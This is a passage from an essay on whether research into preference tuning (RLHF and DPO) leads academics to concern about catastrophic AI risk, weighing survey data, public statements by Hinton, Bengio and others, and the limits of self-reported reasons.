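Of these ideas, scalable oversight is the closest to RLHF. Two years after academics began to take up RLHF in large numbers, most of the academics in this sample barely knew the term "scalable oversight". Some may have known the problem under another name, and Field didn't separate people who had worked on preferences from those who hadn't. The sample also had only about 74 academics, so the percentages could be off by 10 points or so. Still, if preference tuning regularly led people to the problem of supervising AI, more of them should have come across it.

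In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. Agreeing with the first statement doesn't commit a researcher to acting on it, and many of those who agreed probably had no plan to do so.

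The least worried people were also the least familiar with safety ideas, so Field suggested that advocates start by explaining the concepts clearly. Familiarity could well lead to worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which had presumably taught them the vocabulary. Field also tested whether reading an argument changes people's minds, by measuring each person's opinions before and after they read one of four short passages. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on people before and after they train a model on preferences.

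### The reasons people give

The clearest public accounts come from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer thought so. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, told a US Senate subcommittee that July that he and other leading researchers had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it could take a few years or decades.

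Hinton and Bengio both gave the pace of progress as their reason, as the common-cause view predicts. Neither was known for work on preference tuning. Bengio has since turned much of his research towards safety, which shows that alarm at new models can change what researchers study as well as their opinions. Hinton mostly warns about the risks in talks and interviews.

If Habryka was right that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF, then RLHF may still have contributed to what alarmed these researchers, though academic papers on RLHF and DPO did not.

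Researchers have given similar reasons more recently. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development if necessary. Explaining why she signed, Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that the speed of progress had repeatedly surprised her in recent years, no matter how often she updated her predictions. John Schulman co-wrote the 2022 study of overoptimization and knows the failures of RLHF as well as almost anyone, but his public explanation focused on the need for coordination as automated research accelerates progress. Both emphasized speed, which is hardly surprising because the statement they were supporting was about speed.

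Dawn Song's comment on the same statement is closer to what gateway supporters have in mind. She pointed to her team's tests, which show that AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. These tests seem to have strengthened her concern about catastrophic misuse, but they measured what AI agents can do and had nothing to do with training on human preferences. Cybersecurity research may therefore be leading some people to study catastrophic risk in the way that RLHF research was supposed to.

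Of the researchers discussed here, Stephen Casper comes closest to saying that RLHF changed his mind, but studying it only deepened a concern he already had. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie was also already working on AI safety when he turned against RLHF. Supporting the gateway view would require accounts from academics who first became interested in catastrophic risk because of a failure of RLHF or DPO, and none of these researchers has given one.

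Funders have come closer than academic surveys to asking researchers what changed their minds. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people who worked on long-term risks, or seemed likely to, and asked what had influenced them. Many named 80,000 Hours, effective altruism groups and people they had met. Their answers help explain how people entered AI safety before ChatGPT, but can't show what happened to academics who took up RLHF in 2023. The survey also went mainly to people the funder already knew about, many of whom had come through the effective altruism movement. The comments from early MATS alumni have the same weakness.

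### Why self-reports can mislead

People often misremember why they changed their minds. Someone who spent 2023 tuning chatbots and began to worry about catastrophic risk in 2024 might credit GPT-4, because a famous event is easier to recall than a year of small disappointments with a reward model. Such errors would hide some cases where RLHF or DPO work did lead to research on catastrophic risk. Researchers may also overstate the role of that work, especially in job applications, because an applicant to a safety team has a reason to present an old DPO paper as the start of their interest in risk.

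Hinton's and Bengio's accounts show that the pace of progress was enough to change some minds, but not how common that was among younger researchers, who make up most of the people who tune models. Hinton and Bengio were senior, famous and free to change direction. A doctoral student needs a project that a supervisor will approve and a conference will accept, so a concrete problem such as overoptimization could matter far more to a student than it did to them.

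AI Impacts could learn more from the surveys it already runs. It takes its invitation list from published papers, so with its respondents' consent it could compare people who had published on RLHF or DPO with people who hadn't. If a tenth of the 1,580 respondents in 2024 had published on either, the share of those 158 people who put the risk at 10% or more would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A share of 70%, compared with 51% of all respondents, would be a clear difference, but a difference of five points could be due to chance.

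Even a clear difference wouldn't show whether the preference research or the worry came first. To find out, AI Impacts would need to survey the same people before and after their first paper on preferences. Some researchers have probably taken part in more than one round, so it might already have a few such responses. It could also add an open question about what first made someone take the risk seriously. A list of possible answers would be easier to count, but if the list included RLHF, some people who would never have thought of it themselves would tick it.
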